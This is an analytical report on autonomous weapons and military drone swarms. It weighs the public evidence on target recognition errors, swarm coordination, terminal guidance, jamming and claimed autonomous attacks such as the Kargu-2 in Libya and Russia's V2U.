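Attacking a soldier who is surrendering, or who is too badly wounded to defend himself, is unlawful. The SGR-A1, which the South Korean army has since retired, could reportedly recognise surrender by detecting raised arms. Raised arms are the clearest gesture of surrender, but the ICRC points out that there is no agreed way of surrendering. France and Belgium regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States see it as a request to talk. A sensor may have difficulty distinguishing a soldier who is laying down a rifle from one who is about to raise it, and an unconscious soldier makes no gesture for it to detect.

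Soldiers in Ukraine have nevertheless surrendered to machines. The Decoder reports that Russian troops gave up a position to ground robots and drones in an operation without Ukrainian infantry, which President Zelenskyy announced in April 2026. An uncrewed attack is not necessarily autonomous, though. CSIS notes that people controlled the robots remotely in a similar operation in December 2024, so someone could see a gesture and work out what it meant. Remote operators can also wait where a frightened soldier might not, because no one's life depends on shooting first, but a single-use munition that needs no approval to attack has no operator who could decide to wait.

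The software can identify a military truck model correctly and still pick an unlawful target, because civilians may drive the same model. Suppose that the enemy army has sold 10 of its old trucks to farmers in the district from the example above. The software will recognise 80 per cent of these as well, which adds 8 wrong attacks to the 5 on lorries, so 13 of the 21 attacks, or 62 per cent, now hit civilians. A sharper camera would make this worse if it helped the software recognise the model more reliably. The ICRC similarly warns about weapons that look for utility trucks which soldiers have taken over, because fleeing civilians may be driving trucks of the same shape.

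The problem also arises in reverse, when civilian types of vehicle are put to military use. In April 2016 Azerbaijan used Harop munitions against six Armenian targets, including a bus full of volunteers for the fighting. The operators reportedly kept a person in control. A target profile that rejects buses, as Brimstone's reportedly does, would have excluded that bus, but a profile that accepts buses would also accept one carrying families. No profile setting can handle both cases correctly, because the buses differ in who is inside.

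Decoys make target recognition fail. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and dummy artillery. Because decoys are made to look like real targets, the software may misidentify them far more often than the 1 per cent assumed for ordinary lorries. A perfect copy of a truck would be attacked as often as a real one. An attack on a decoy in an empty field only wastes a munition, but an attack on one near a village can harm the people who live there.

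CSIS reports both that decoys cause errors in recognition software and that the software identifies decoys that fool people. Both can be true at different times, because developers retrain their software on new images and the other side then changes its decoys. An additional sensor helps to some extent. Skydio, an American company, equips one of its reconnaissance drones with a heat-sensing camera that lets operators judge whether a vehicle has run recently. But a cold tank may be an inflatable decoy or a real tank that has stood still all night, so a target profile that required a warm engine would miss some real tanks.

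## How many can act together

Kayser's list of growing capabilities also includes the number of systems that can operate together. A large launch does not by itself show that the systems can do this. In June 2025 Iran sent more than 100 drones towards Israel, 1,700 kilometres away, in what military strategists sometimes call a rudimentary swarm, according to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*. Crews had loaded the routes before launch, and the drones could not change course in response to events on the way. They strained Israel's defences by their number, but they did not coordinate with one another.

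### What makes a group a swarm

The drones in a swarm must exchange information and adjust to one another. One way to check for this is to ask whether, if one drone crashed, any other would change what it was doing without a person's instruction. In a mass launch like Iran's, none would. In a scripted formation, the others would keep to their paths and leave a gap. When one operator steers several drones, the others may well change course, but only because the operator tells them to.

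Many people use "swarm" more loosely. In *What Is a Drone Swarm?*, Becher counts aerial light shows among the uses of swarms. The British Army used the term "swarming" for a demonstration whose stand-out feature, according to an officer involved, was one operator controlling more than one drone at a time. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) acknowledges this loose usage but adds that the term implies coordination across a shared network.

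The drones in a light show don't respond to each other, even when there are several thousand of them. Software works out every path before take-off, and each drone follows its own path on a fixed schedule. If one crashes, the others don't fill the gap. Light shows still shape what people expect of military swarms, including visions of Chinese drone clouds over Taiwan, according to *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI.

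A salvo of British Brimstone missiles comes closer to being a swarm. The first missile attacks the highest-priority target, the second attacks the next, and so on. If ten missiles each attacked one of ten targets at random, they would hit only six or seven different targets on average, but with an agreed order they can cover all ten. The salvo is still not a swarm, because the missiles don't exchange anything, although the Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* counts it among the simplest kinds. Each missile only has to detect the same targets as the others and follow its own place in the order. On this description, if the first missile fails, the second still attacks its own target. Four American bombs that the US Air Force tested in 2021 under its Golden Horde programme do qualify, since they communicated after release to divide the targets among themselves.

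Russia's V2U attack drones can act together, though only barely. According to the Straits Times, each drone in a group has wings of a different colour, which marks its place in the order of attack. A red drone might take the most important target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone's camera shows that the red one has missed, the orange drone takes over its target. The drones coordinate by sight instead of by radio, and each needs to watch only the one ahead of it. This also makes the group fragile, because a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack out of turn and cause those behind it to do the same. Drones can coordinate an attack in this way whether they select the targets themselves or a person does.

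A group can also have a good deal of autonomy without being a swarm. In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched 117 quadcopters from trucks parked near Russian air bases. Pilots steered them remotely, and if the signal failed, software trained on images of bombers took over and completed the attack. Scientific American considers a group more than a mass launch once its members can identify targets without continuous steering. That ability makes each drone more autonomous but doesn't require the drones to coordinate, and as far as published accounts show, each quadcopter flew independently of the others.

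### Controllers, leaders and local rules

In a centrally controlled group, every drone reports to one computer, which sends back orders. The computer can work out a good plan because it has every drone's reports, but a drone that loses its link gets no new orders, and if the computer fails, none of the drones do. RUSI describes experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2006 that took weeks to plan and used a ground computer to feed data to small numbers of drones. A group like this can still be a swarm if the software changes one drone's orders because of what another has reported, but not if one operator makes those changes by hand.

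A group can instead follow a leader. In an American demonstration at Camp Blanding, Florida, in January 2026, one drone guided three others to their targets. With a leader, four drones need only three communication links, rather than the six needed to connect every pair. But the group is vulnerable to losing its leader unless another drone can take over.

Swarms that follow local rules need neither a leader nor a central computer. Most experimental swarms build on a model of flocking birds that the computer graphics researcher Craig Reynolds published in 1987. Each simulated bird follows three rules: stay close to the others, avoid collisions and fly at roughly the same speed as its neighbours. If a bird disappears from the middle of the flock, its neighbours drift into the gap to stay close to the rest, the birds around them adjust in turn, and the flock closes up without anyone calculating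 a new formation.

The best-known military example is the American Perdix test of 2016, in which fighter aircraft dropped small drones. According to the Czech article *Sestřelit jeden nestačí. Roje dronů ukazují děsivou podobu války budoucnosti* (Centrum.cz), the drones had no leader and shared decisions across the group, which adapted as members joined and left. A person still oversaw the whole operation. Flocking rules keep a group together but don't assign it tasks, so designers have to add rules for dividing up work, and it becomes hard to predict the whole group's behaviour from the rules for one member.

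### Why a larger group is harder to coordinate

If every drone exchanges information directly with every other, a group of n drones has n(n − 1)/2 links, because each drone links to n − 1 others and each link joins two drones. Three drones have 3 links and 25 have 300. A group of 100, four times as large, has 4,950, more than 16 times as many.

This overstates the burden on the radios, because a drone can broadcast its position once to every drone in range. But the drones share the same frequencies and have to take turns transmitting, and those out of range of each other need drones in between to relay their messages, an arrangement called a mesh network. In the simplest version, every drone repeats every message once, so one round of updates among n drones takes n × n transmissions, which is 9 for 3 drones, 625 for 25 and 10,000 for 100.

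Designers can avoid most of this traffic by letting each drone communicate only with its neighbours. If each of 100 drones has six neighbours, the group needs 300 links, the same number as 25 drones that all communicate with one another. But information takes longer to spread because it passes from neighbour to neighbour. Drones on opposite sides of the group therefore briefly act on different information, and two of them may set off for the same target.

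Experts give different estimates of how many drones can act together. RUSI says one person can now control 100 vehicles, although a 2007 study predicted that nobody would reliably control more than five, even with perfect autonomy. It credits better software for managing radio signals, which used to collide. The Straits Times reports that Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are still two or three years away, largely because mesh networks are hard to scale up. These estimates could both be right, because RUSI's is about how many vehicles one person can control, while the analysts' is about how many drones can coordinate among themselves.

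### Public demonstrations since 2015

The table uses the same grades of evidence as earlier sections. The last column has a note where a video confirms that the drones flew but not how they coordinated. The sources are RUSI for the 2015 test, Centrum.cz for the Perdix and OFFSET trials, and Scientific American for the Golden Horde bombs.

| Date | Place | Number | What the members worked out themselves | Evidence |
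|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | United States, Naval Postgraduate School | 50 | Little, for lack of computing power on board | Demonstrated |
| October 2016 | China Lake, California (Perdix) | 103 | Their formation, as drones joined and left | Demonstrated |
| 2021 | White Sands, New Mexico (Golden Horde) | 4 bombs | Which bomb would hit which target | Demonstrated |
| Late 2021 | United States (OFFSET) | Over 300, including ground vehicles | Part of how to carry out tasks that operators set | Demonstrated |
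| January 2025 | Sweden | 10 | Not shown | Flight on video; coordination claimed |
| By September 2025 | Ukraine (Swarmer) | Up to 25 | Not published for groups of this size | Claimed |
| January 2026 | China, National University of Defense Technology | Over 200 | Who does which task, and when to switch roles | Claimed |
| January 2026 | Camp Blanding, Florida | 3 or 4 | How to reach the targets at nearly the same time | Strikes demonstrated; details of coordination claimed |
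| March 2026 | China (Atlas) | Up to 96 | Spacing and, reportedly, which vehicle was the target | One strike on video; 96 claimed |
| April 2026 | Keşan, Turkey | 15 | Their formation and the timing of dives | Flight demonstrated; coordination claimed |
| May 2026 | Smoky Hill, Kansas | Up to 1,000 | Not published | Claimed |
| June 2026 | Salisbury Plain, Britain | Up to 6 | How to divide up a search sector | Demonstrated |
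| August 2026 | Turkey | 10 | Their formation | Flight on video; coordination claimed |
| From May to September 2026 | Britain (Army test bed) | 8 | Not published in detail | Demonstrated |
| September 2026 | United States (Lockheed Martin) | Not published | The shape of a barrier against another swarm | Claimed |

The largest documented total is more than 300 machines, at the end of 2021. It comes from OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that aimed to let one person direct 250 drones. Before the final experiment, Roque's *DARPA hosting final drone swarm demo in November* reported that two contractors would each try to have one operator control more than 200 air and ground robots. DARPA afterwards described joint operations by two test set-ups with more than 300 machines between them, so this was not a single swarm of 300 drones. The experiment was research and involved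 no armed attack.

Since then, the larger numbers have mostly been claims. A US Air National Guard unit showed state leaders a commercial system in Kansas in May 2026. In the unit's own account, *184th Wing Point Defense Battle Lab tests autonomous drone swarms*, Root (2026) writes that the vendor can coordinate up to 1,000 small drones with one operator, but does not say how many flew that day. The unit wanted the drones to play the enemy in defence exercises, and a scripted formation might be enough for that.

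Chinese state television is the source for both Chinese entries. According to Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) in *PLA Watch*, in January 2026 it described a test in which one soldier could control more than 200 drones while algorithms assigned tasks and switched drones between reconnaissance, diversion and strike. Two months later it showed footage of Atlas, a system whose launch vehicle carries 48 drones. CCTV+'s *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026) reports that Atlas picked out a command vehicle from three similar-looking targets and that a drone hit it. The vehicle releases one drone every three seconds, so it needs more than two minutes to launch all 48, and launching 96 would take two vehicles. The footage ends with an animation of a swarm, which isn't evidence that 96 drones have flown together.

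Atlas's engineers also say that the drones can complete a mission together "even with zero signal". Hosford (2026), in *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, thinks that similar claims from Chinese civilian companies lend this some credibility, but those claims are also unverified, so they are weak support. "Zero signal" could mean that the drones have lost contact only with their operator and can still communicate with each other. It could also mean that they have no signal of any kind, in which case they must watch each other, as V2Us do, or follow a plan made in advance, as a Brimstone salvo does.

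The American demonstration at Camp Blanding was much smaller, but its drones carried live explosives and blew up inflatable tanks. Accounts of it differ. DefenseScoop reports that four drones, one of them the leader, took part on 8 January. Auterion, which supplied the software, says three armed drones hit three targets on 13 January, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026). The numbers would agree if the leader was unarmed and the other three drones were armed, but the dates suggest either two events or a mistake. Auterion's chief executive told the Straits Times that the drones communicate to attack targets in order of priority and that if one is lost, another takes over its target. A defence official would not tell DefenseScoop whether the demonstration had used AI.

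In March 2026 the Turkish drone maker Baykar flew five K2s, large one-way attack drones with a 200-kilogram warhead. Baykar says each drone used its own sensors and software to work out its position relative to the others (FlightGlobal, *Baykar aces AI-enabled drone swarm trials with five new 'K2 Kamikaze' aircraft*). In April ten smaller Sivrisinek loitering munitions joined them, and Daily Sabah reported a final V formation of 18 aircraft. Five and ten make 15, so the 18 probably includes the three larger Baykar drones that escorted and filmed the flight. That would fit Cranny-Evans's description of a mixture of autonomous and remotely operated drones (*Baykar demonstrates autonomous swarm with K2 strike drone*, 2026). The Sivrisineks dived on designated coordinates, according to Hürriyet Daily News (*Türkiye's Baykar unveils next-generation homegrown drones*, 2026), so the dives did not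 require the autonomous target detection that Baykar also advertises. By August the company had doubled the K2 formation to ten (Quwa, *Baykar Doubles K2 Kamikaze Drone Swarm to Ten Aircraft*, 2026). Flying in formation shows that the drones can keep their distance from one another, but not that they can divide up targets.

The European trials are smaller and mostly concern reconnaissance. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a Swedish video of ten quadcopters sending back pictures from above snowy forests. On Salisbury Plain, Australian, British and American soldiers assigned an area, and software divided it among up to six drones, which scanned their parts and sent images to the operators. Earlier exercises had used two drones, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026). Separately,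 the British government laboratory Dstl has given the army a test bed of eight drones, and soldiers have completed eight weeks of experiments with it. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reports that the French company Thales has begun flight trials of a swarming system for one operator.

Lockheed Martin's September 2026 test was unusual because the swarm was defensive. As the attacking drones changed course, the defending drones rearranged themselves to stay in their way. According to the company, as reported in Mediafax's Romanian report *Noul război*, the formation held even when some drones temporarily lost their connection. If outsiders can confirm this, the swarm passed a harder test than adding ten more aircraft to a V formation.

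### Swarms in combat

Israel reportedly used the first combat swarm in Gaza in 2021 to track down Hamas groups that were firing rockets. The Straits Times notes that it is unclear how the drones communicated. The evidence that Israel used the drones is therefore stronger than the evidence that they acted as a swarm, and the case doesn't establish how many drones adjusted to one another.

The Ukrainian company Swarmer makes software that links a scout drone to bombers, usually one scout and two bombers under a single operator. The bombers are large quadcopters that can drop 25 small bombs or grenades along a trench. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) describes a night operation. The operator set a search area and commanded the drones to attack once they had located a target. The scout identified the target and plotted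 a route, and the bombers' software determined the exact moment of release.

The phrase "Once they had located a target" doesn't make clear when the operator gave the order. The operator may have given it in advance, in which case software chose the target, or only after seeing the target on the scout's video. The Straits Times writes that the operator uses the scout to find a target and that the bombers then attack it automatically, which fits the second reading better. Either way, the group meets the definition of a swarm, because the bombers act on what the scout finds and coordinate their timing.

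Ukrainian forces first used Swarmer's software to lay mines, about a year before these reports of September 2025. An anonymous officer said his unit had used it more than 100 times, typically with three drones, and there are reports of groups of eight. Swarmer says it has tested 25 drones together and was preparing a test with 100, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Uses Autonomous Drone Swarm Against Russian Forces*. United24 Media's *Ukraine just changed warfare forever with AI guided attack drone swarms* reported that analysts called these missions the first known routine use of swarms in war. All of these accounts rely on one article in *The Wall Street Journal*, so they don't corroborate one another. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* noted that Swarmer also advertises more than 10,000 missions, but that figure covers the company's software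 in general, not just swarm attacks.

Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, leaves more to the operator. Its first-person-view drones, which a pilot would normally fly using video from the onboard camera, find their own way to an area and circle there while communicating by radio. The operator identifies targets and instructs the drones to strike them. A Ukrainian soldier told the Straits Times that Pasika had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast for individually piloted drones. Whether Pasika is a swarm depends on how the drones use the information they exchange. If they use it only to avoid collisions, they coordinate their flight but not their attacks.

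The Straits Times also mentions Russian reports of 300 to 400 Ukrainian drones striking along a narrow front in March 2026, and suggests that swarms may have played a role. They may have, but an attack by several hundred pilots, or one with carefully timed launches, could look the same. RUSI judges that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale in Ukraine. This is compatible with the officer's account, because a hundred missions with three drones each add up to 300 flights, while Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024 according to CSIS.

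### Why combat groups stay small

Engineers have more time to prepare drones for a trial than they would at the front. At a Ukrainian demonstration in 2024, five Swarmer engineers needed about 20 minutes to prepare three scouts and two bombers, according to OODA Loop's *The robots are coming* (2024). The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) reported that the Salisbury Plain experiment lasted three weeks, and the first two were for preparation and planning. Jamming at the front also disrupts communication between drones, which does more harm the more they depend on each other's messages. CSIS found in March 2025 that swarming in Ukraine was still at the stage of small experiments, and concluded that real swarms would need substantial advances in algorithms, communications and real-time decision-making.

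Many targets also don't need a large group. A trench may need one scout and two bombers, and 22 more drones would add little. Better individual drones reduce the number needed further. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises a drone's chance of reaching its target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so that one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. These figures are consistent. If each drone independently has a 15 per cent chance of success, eight drones have a 73 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.85⁸), slightly less than a single drone with a 75 per cent chance.

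This reason for small groups would not apply to an attack on many targets at once, or on one with strong defences. RUSI thinks dozens of drones attacking together could exhaust the interceptors that protect a tank. So the small groups in Ukraine may partly reflect the kind of war the two armies have been fighting, as well as the limits of the technology. The public record may also be out of date, since armies have little reason to announce a larger swarm that works. In *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, Kryzhanivska (2026), who interviewed Swarmer that spring, saw clear progress but found no one willing to predict when the shift to AI-driven swarms would be complete.

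### Counting drones per operator instead

RUSI argues that armies can benefit sooner by having one person run many drones than by waiting for collectively intelligent swarms. It prefers the term "single operator, multi-platform" for what armies can do today. In its view, the number of drones per operator matters most because trained people are scarcer than drones. By RUSI's count, Ukraine trained only 5,000 operators last year, and each depends on drivers, engineers and communications specialists. One operator with a planning app could direct tens of long-range drones, each with some simple automatic responses, such as returning when jammed.

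The approach also avoids much of the networking problem. An attack by ten operators with ten drones each might look to a defender much like an attack by a single group of 100. But if the drones exchange information only within their own groups, they need at most 450 links, compared with up to 4,950 for the single group.

But the number of drones per operator is easy to inflate. A light show has thousands of drones and perhaps one person at the controls, which is a higher ratio than any military swarm has. The ratio also leaves out everyone except the operator. A Swarmer mission with three drones has one operator but needs three people, according to United24 Media, or one person per drone. Nor does the ratio measure how much the operator still decides. Someone who identifies every target for ten Pasika drones does a very different job from someone who gives 96 Atlas drones a mission and watches.

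Swarm size matters more when the members' tasks depend on one another, as they do in a search. The drones on Salisbury Plain divided their sector so that none would waste time over ground that another had scanned. This works better than wandering at random, for the same reason that parallel strips did in the Mini Harpy example. An operator could draw the same division on a map before launch, but the drones' ability to coordinate becomes useful when one crashes halfway through and the other five have to divide up the ground it had not searched.

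## Which tasks run without a human

Software can now do nearly every job in an air attack, from take-off to the final dive. Engineers had automated most of these jobs separately before 1980, but in expensive missiles and large aircraft. The main change since then is that small, cheap drones can do several of them in a row. This supports the last item on Kayser's list, the types of task that weapons can perform without human involvement. There is much less evidence about whether armies let the software choose the target.

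### From take-off to damage assessment

The table gives an early example of each task being automated, though not necessarily the first. The third column is a rough judgement because nobody publishes counts for most of these tasks.

| Task | Early automated example | How common it is now | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off and landing | An American transport aircraft that crossed the Atlantic under automatic control, 1947 | Common on large uncrewed aircraft, less so on small attack drones | Prepare, arm and launch |
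| Navigation | V-1 flying bomb, Germany, 1944 | Nearly universal in loitering munitions and long-range drones | Choose the destination and usually the route |
| Finding | Mark 24 homing torpedo, United States, 1943 | Routine in air defence and at sea, growing on land | Decide where to look |
| Identifying | Target recognition software, 1970s | Common as an aid to an operator | Check the match |
| Tracking | SCR-584 anti-aircraft radar, United States, 1944 | Routine in air defence, spreading to small drones | Mark the target |
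| Choosing | Contact mines, 19th century | Routine against incoming missiles, rare and mostly unconfirmed in drones | Usually approve each target |
| Final approach | Mark 24 torpedo, 1943 | Routine in missiles, increasingly common in drones | Correct or call off the attack while the link lasts |
| Damage assessment | No clear early case | Rare | Most of the work |

Landing on a ship has been automated in more than one way. In 2006 an American Fire Scout helicopter drone landed by itself on a warship, guided by a radar on the ship. TechRadar's *US Navy flies pilotless drone onto pitching ship in GPS-jammed test* describes new software that lands an aircraft using its own cameras and motion sensors, without special equipment aboard the ship. The Navy still has to confirm the software's performance in operational testing.

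With automated navigation, people do much of their work in the days before launch. CSIS reports that a Ukrainian long-range drone may follow a route of more than 1,000 waypoints, which planners draw up from intelligence about Russian air defences. An operator of one such drone, the Lyutyi, said he receives a 15-to-20-page document that sets out the mission minute by minute. In early 2025 the Lyutyi flew parts of the route by itself, but a person mainly flew the last approach by hand, to targets more than 1,250 kilometres away. With small drones at the front, a pilot often flies most of the route and software flies the last part.

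Software also does part of the search for targets before any weapon takes off. Ukraine's defence ministry uses it to rank live drone video, so that analysts see active fighting before empty fields. People still did most of the classifying when CSIS examined the system. The founder of Griselda, a Ukrainian company that sells software for transcribing and sorting intercepted messages, estimates that it cuts the human labour in those tasks by 99 per cent.

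Damage assessment has changed least. After a single-use munition hits, somebody has to send another drone or rely on the last images it sent. Ukrainian analysts watch the same video streams and log destroyed vehicles on a shared map. Software can recognise a tank, but judging from above whether a damaged tank still works is harder.

### What a machine can do and what it may do

A weapon may have a mode that an army's rules forbid or that the crew leaves switched off. The developer of ZIR, the Ukrainian recognition module described earlier, told CSIS that its system could receive a mission to find and attack targets within a set zone without any communication. But CSIS found in the same study that when Ukrainian units used such software, people still made the decisions to attack.

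The percentage of a process that is automated doesn't show whether a human chooses the target. According to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, a Ukrainian news report from August 2026, the defence ministry said that technology already exists to automate up to 95 per cent of the process of intercepting enemy drones. The operator only determines the target, and the system does the rest. But the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on who chooses the target, so an interceptor that chose its own target and needed an operator for everything else would be closer to an autonomous weapon than this one.

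### How terminal guidance works

Terminal guidance, which steers a drone onto its target at the end of the flight, is the clearest case of a task that armies have automated and allowed to run without a human. The pilot flies the drone to the area and searches its video for a target. When a truck appears, the pilot marks it with a switch. The software stores what that patch of the image looks like, finds the best match in each new frame, and steers to bring the match back to the centre of the picture. The pilot can still make small corrections while the link holds, but the drone continues to the marked truck if the link fails.

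Weapons have long been able to steer themselves to a target that a person has chosen. In 1967 American pilots in Vietnam began dropping the Walleye, a bomb with a television camera in its nose. The pilot picked out the target on a cockpit screen and locked the bomb onto it before release, and the bomb then steered itself. This kind of guidance is now cheaper. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its module for small drones cost about $50 to $100.

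Small drones with such features were still scarce in 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the drones it built that year. By August 2026 many Ukrainian drones could lock on to a target, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which relays a Business Insider report. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for a Ukrainian drone regiment, called the function very useful because pilots often lose the signal before impact. Its use has clearly grown since 2024, but neither he nor UNIAN gave the share of drones that have it, so the size of the increase is unclear.

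Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the truck. The classification becomes harder if the truck drives behind a barn, where the software may lose it and then find a similar truck on the other side. If the designers programmed the drone to abandon the attack when it loses its target, the person's choice still governs the attack. If they programmed it to look for another object of the same kind, the software selects a new target that nobody approved. Two drones with the same hardware and the same advertised features could differ on this rule.

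The software can also fail. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a June 2025 assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, cites reports of faults in the automatic lock-on of Russia's Lancet-3. It found that drones with these functions still relied on an operator to identify targets.

### The reported hit rates

CSIS reported in March 2025 that success rates rose from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent with software guidance. It based these figures on the same interviews as its recognition distances. Some of the manufacturers it interviewed sell the guidance, and CSIS cites no controlled trial.

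The study's figures leave some doubt about the size of the improvement. It reports that guided drones are three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits a starting rate of 20 per cent but not 10, since a rise from 10 to 70 per cent would be sevenfold. Elsewhere it gives success rates of 10 to 15 per cent for most cheap drone missions and 30 to 50 per cent for highly skilled pilots. The 70–80 per cent rate for guided drones is 1.4 to 2.7 times the rate for skilled pilots, so the software may help novices far more than experts. That would fit the finding that soldiers can learn to use it in half an hour to a day.

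The success rate also depends on which missions are counted. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones and 40 crash, lose their link or find nothing before the pilot can mark a target. If 45 of the remaining 60 hit, the success rate is 75 per cent of the drones that locked on, but only 45 per cent of those launched. CSIS's figure could be either rate. "Hit" can also be defined loosely, because the drones land within what operators call a reasonable radius, which may disable a tank without destroying it.

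A large improvement is still plausible. To raise the success rate from 15 to 75 per cent, the software has to turn about 70 per cent of failures into hits. CSIS lists the main causes of failure as pilot error, jamming, hills and buildings that block the signal, and moving targets. These tend to cause failures in the last stretch of the flight, where the software takes over. The software doesn't help when a drone is shot down or its warhead fails.

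A fair test would fit guidance modules to every second drone from the same batch, give both kinds to the same crews on the same days, and count every launch. Without such a test, a comparison may partly reflect which units received better drones. A unit that gets scarce modules may also have better pilots, or may save the modules for easier targets, such as tanks in open fields on clear days.

### Why jamming favours software

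A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that a drone uses, so that the drone cannot pick out the pilot's signal. A jammer near the target has an advantage because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If a drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 500 metres from a jammer of equal power, the jammer is 20 times closer, so in open air its signal is 400 times as strong as the pilot's when it reaches the drone. The link is therefore most likely to fail in the last stretch, when the pilot needs it most, but onboard software can work there without a link.

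A low-flying drone can also lose radio contact behind a hill, and a Ukrainian commander said that his own side's jamming often interferes with Ukrainian drones. The Hornet, a mid-range drone that Ukraine uses, communicates through a satellite terminal, and Zhluktenko said that steep dives sometimes cut the connection. Even a working link can be slow, and CSIS mentions delays of two to three seconds, in which a car at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres.

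Jamming is one of the main drivers of autonomy, as UNN and Russell both argue, but it has also led to many more drones that depend entirely on a human pilot. The Institute for the Study of War found that both sides had trouble getting machine learning to work at the front in 2024 and early 2025, and turned to fibre-optic drones instead. A thin cable connects these drones to the pilot, and because radio jamming cannot affect it, the pilot keeps full control to the end, within the length of the cable.

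Jamming explains automated navigation and terminal guidance well, but it explains automated target choice less well, because a pilot who can see the target before the link fails can mark it. Software has to choose only where the link fails before anything worth attacking has come into view, for instance far behind the front. A shortage of people is a separate motive for automation. A representative of the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics, quoted by 24 Канал, said that autonomous functions also let one operator control more machines, which matters for the smaller of two armies.

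### The Harpy, and the operator added to it

The Israeli Harpy is the oldest aerial weapon in this record that can select its own target. Once it reaches its programmed area, it circles until it detects a matching radar signal, then dives into the source. If the radar stops transmitting during the dive, it can break off and resume circling.

In 2009 the same company unveiled the Harop, a larger successor with a camera and a two-way link. The operator watches the video, selects the target, approves the attack and can call it off late in the dive. Because the Harop can also home in on radar, some analysts say it could attack without an operator. But its main selling point was that a person could now use it against a vehicle, a building or a radar that was not transmitting.

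Between 1986 and 2009, these weapons became able to attack more types of target but depended more on their operators. Simple electronics could match a radar signal, but software at the time could not reliably tell a launcher from a lorry in a video image, so the operator had to do it. Similarly, Britain's Brimstone missile started with only a radar seeker that searched for armoured vehicles, and later gained a laser mode that lets a crew point out one vehicle.

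This counter-trend shows that buyers have wanted a person involved where targets are easily confused with other objects. It may not last, because operators were added partly to make up for limits in automatic recognition, and that reason disappears as recognition improves. The Mini Harpy of 2019 already offers both arrangements. It needs an operator when it finds targets by camera, but not when it homes in on radar signals. An army that let the camera choose targets without an operator would be doing what the Harop's designers avoided.

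### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous claim of an autonomous attack comes from a 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo. According to the panel, forces loyal to the government in Tripoli pushed back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020, with Turkish help. The panel writes that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It adds that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without needing a data link to the operator, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

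The panel's firmest finding is a transfer of Kargu-2s to Libya, which it dates to 27 May 2020 and attributes to Turkey. The "or" in the panel's first sentence leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or an ordinary armed drone attacked any given convoy. The second sentence describes what the weapons could do without a link, which doesn't show that crews had cut the link. The panel gives no source in that passage for how the weapons were programmed. The Kargu-2 also had a manual mode, as KPBS (2021) noted, so wreckage would not show which mode the crew had used. STM denied that the Kargu-2 could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

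Later accounts overstated the passage. A press article reprinted in the ICRC's online casebook says Haftar's forces suffered "significant casualties" from the drones, but the panel wrote that Pantsir air-defence systems "suffered significant casualties". The article adds that the report never states outright that the weapons killed anyone, and the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from the US military academy at West Point, makes the same point.

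A less noticed entry in the same UN report lists a Harpy, identified on 6 April 2020, among the transfers to the Tripoli side. The list doesn't include what the munition attacked, if anything. But a Harpy needs no operator, according to its maker, so if one did hit a radar in Libya, that would be a better candidate for an autonomous attack than anything the panel described about the Kargu-2.

### Russia's V2U

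The V2U, the small winged attack drone whose groups coordinate by wing colour, has left more physical evidence. Most of it has passed through Ukrainian military intelligence and Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence ministry.

| Date | What Ukrainian sources reported |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Photographs show the drone at a public event in Kazan, Russia |
| February 2025 | First known combat use, in the Sumy region |
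| May 2025 | Russia launches 30 to 50 a day |
| June 2025 | Military intelligence says the drone searches for and selects targets by itself; it also carries a modem |
| September 2025 | At least three recovered drones have no modem |
| January 2026 | A V2U hits an industrial area in Kharkiv |
| February 2026 | A recovered V2U has a modem again, of a different kind |

The first three rows come from Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), which qualifies its assessment with "if these reports are true". *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes the military intelligence service calling autonomous target selection the drone's key feature. A person could also steer that version over a mobile phone network, according to Telegraf's *Угроза будущего* (2026), so a drone with this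 link may have chosen its own targets or been flown by a pilot.

In September, Beskrestnov found three V2U drones without a modem. He concluded, according to Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*, that the V2U now navigates and attacks alone. The missing modem means that nobody steered those drones after launch, but it doesn't show that they chose their targets, because a drone without a modem can also fly to fixed coordinates, as the early Gerans did. The V2U's camera and computer don't show this either, since it probably needs them to navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures.

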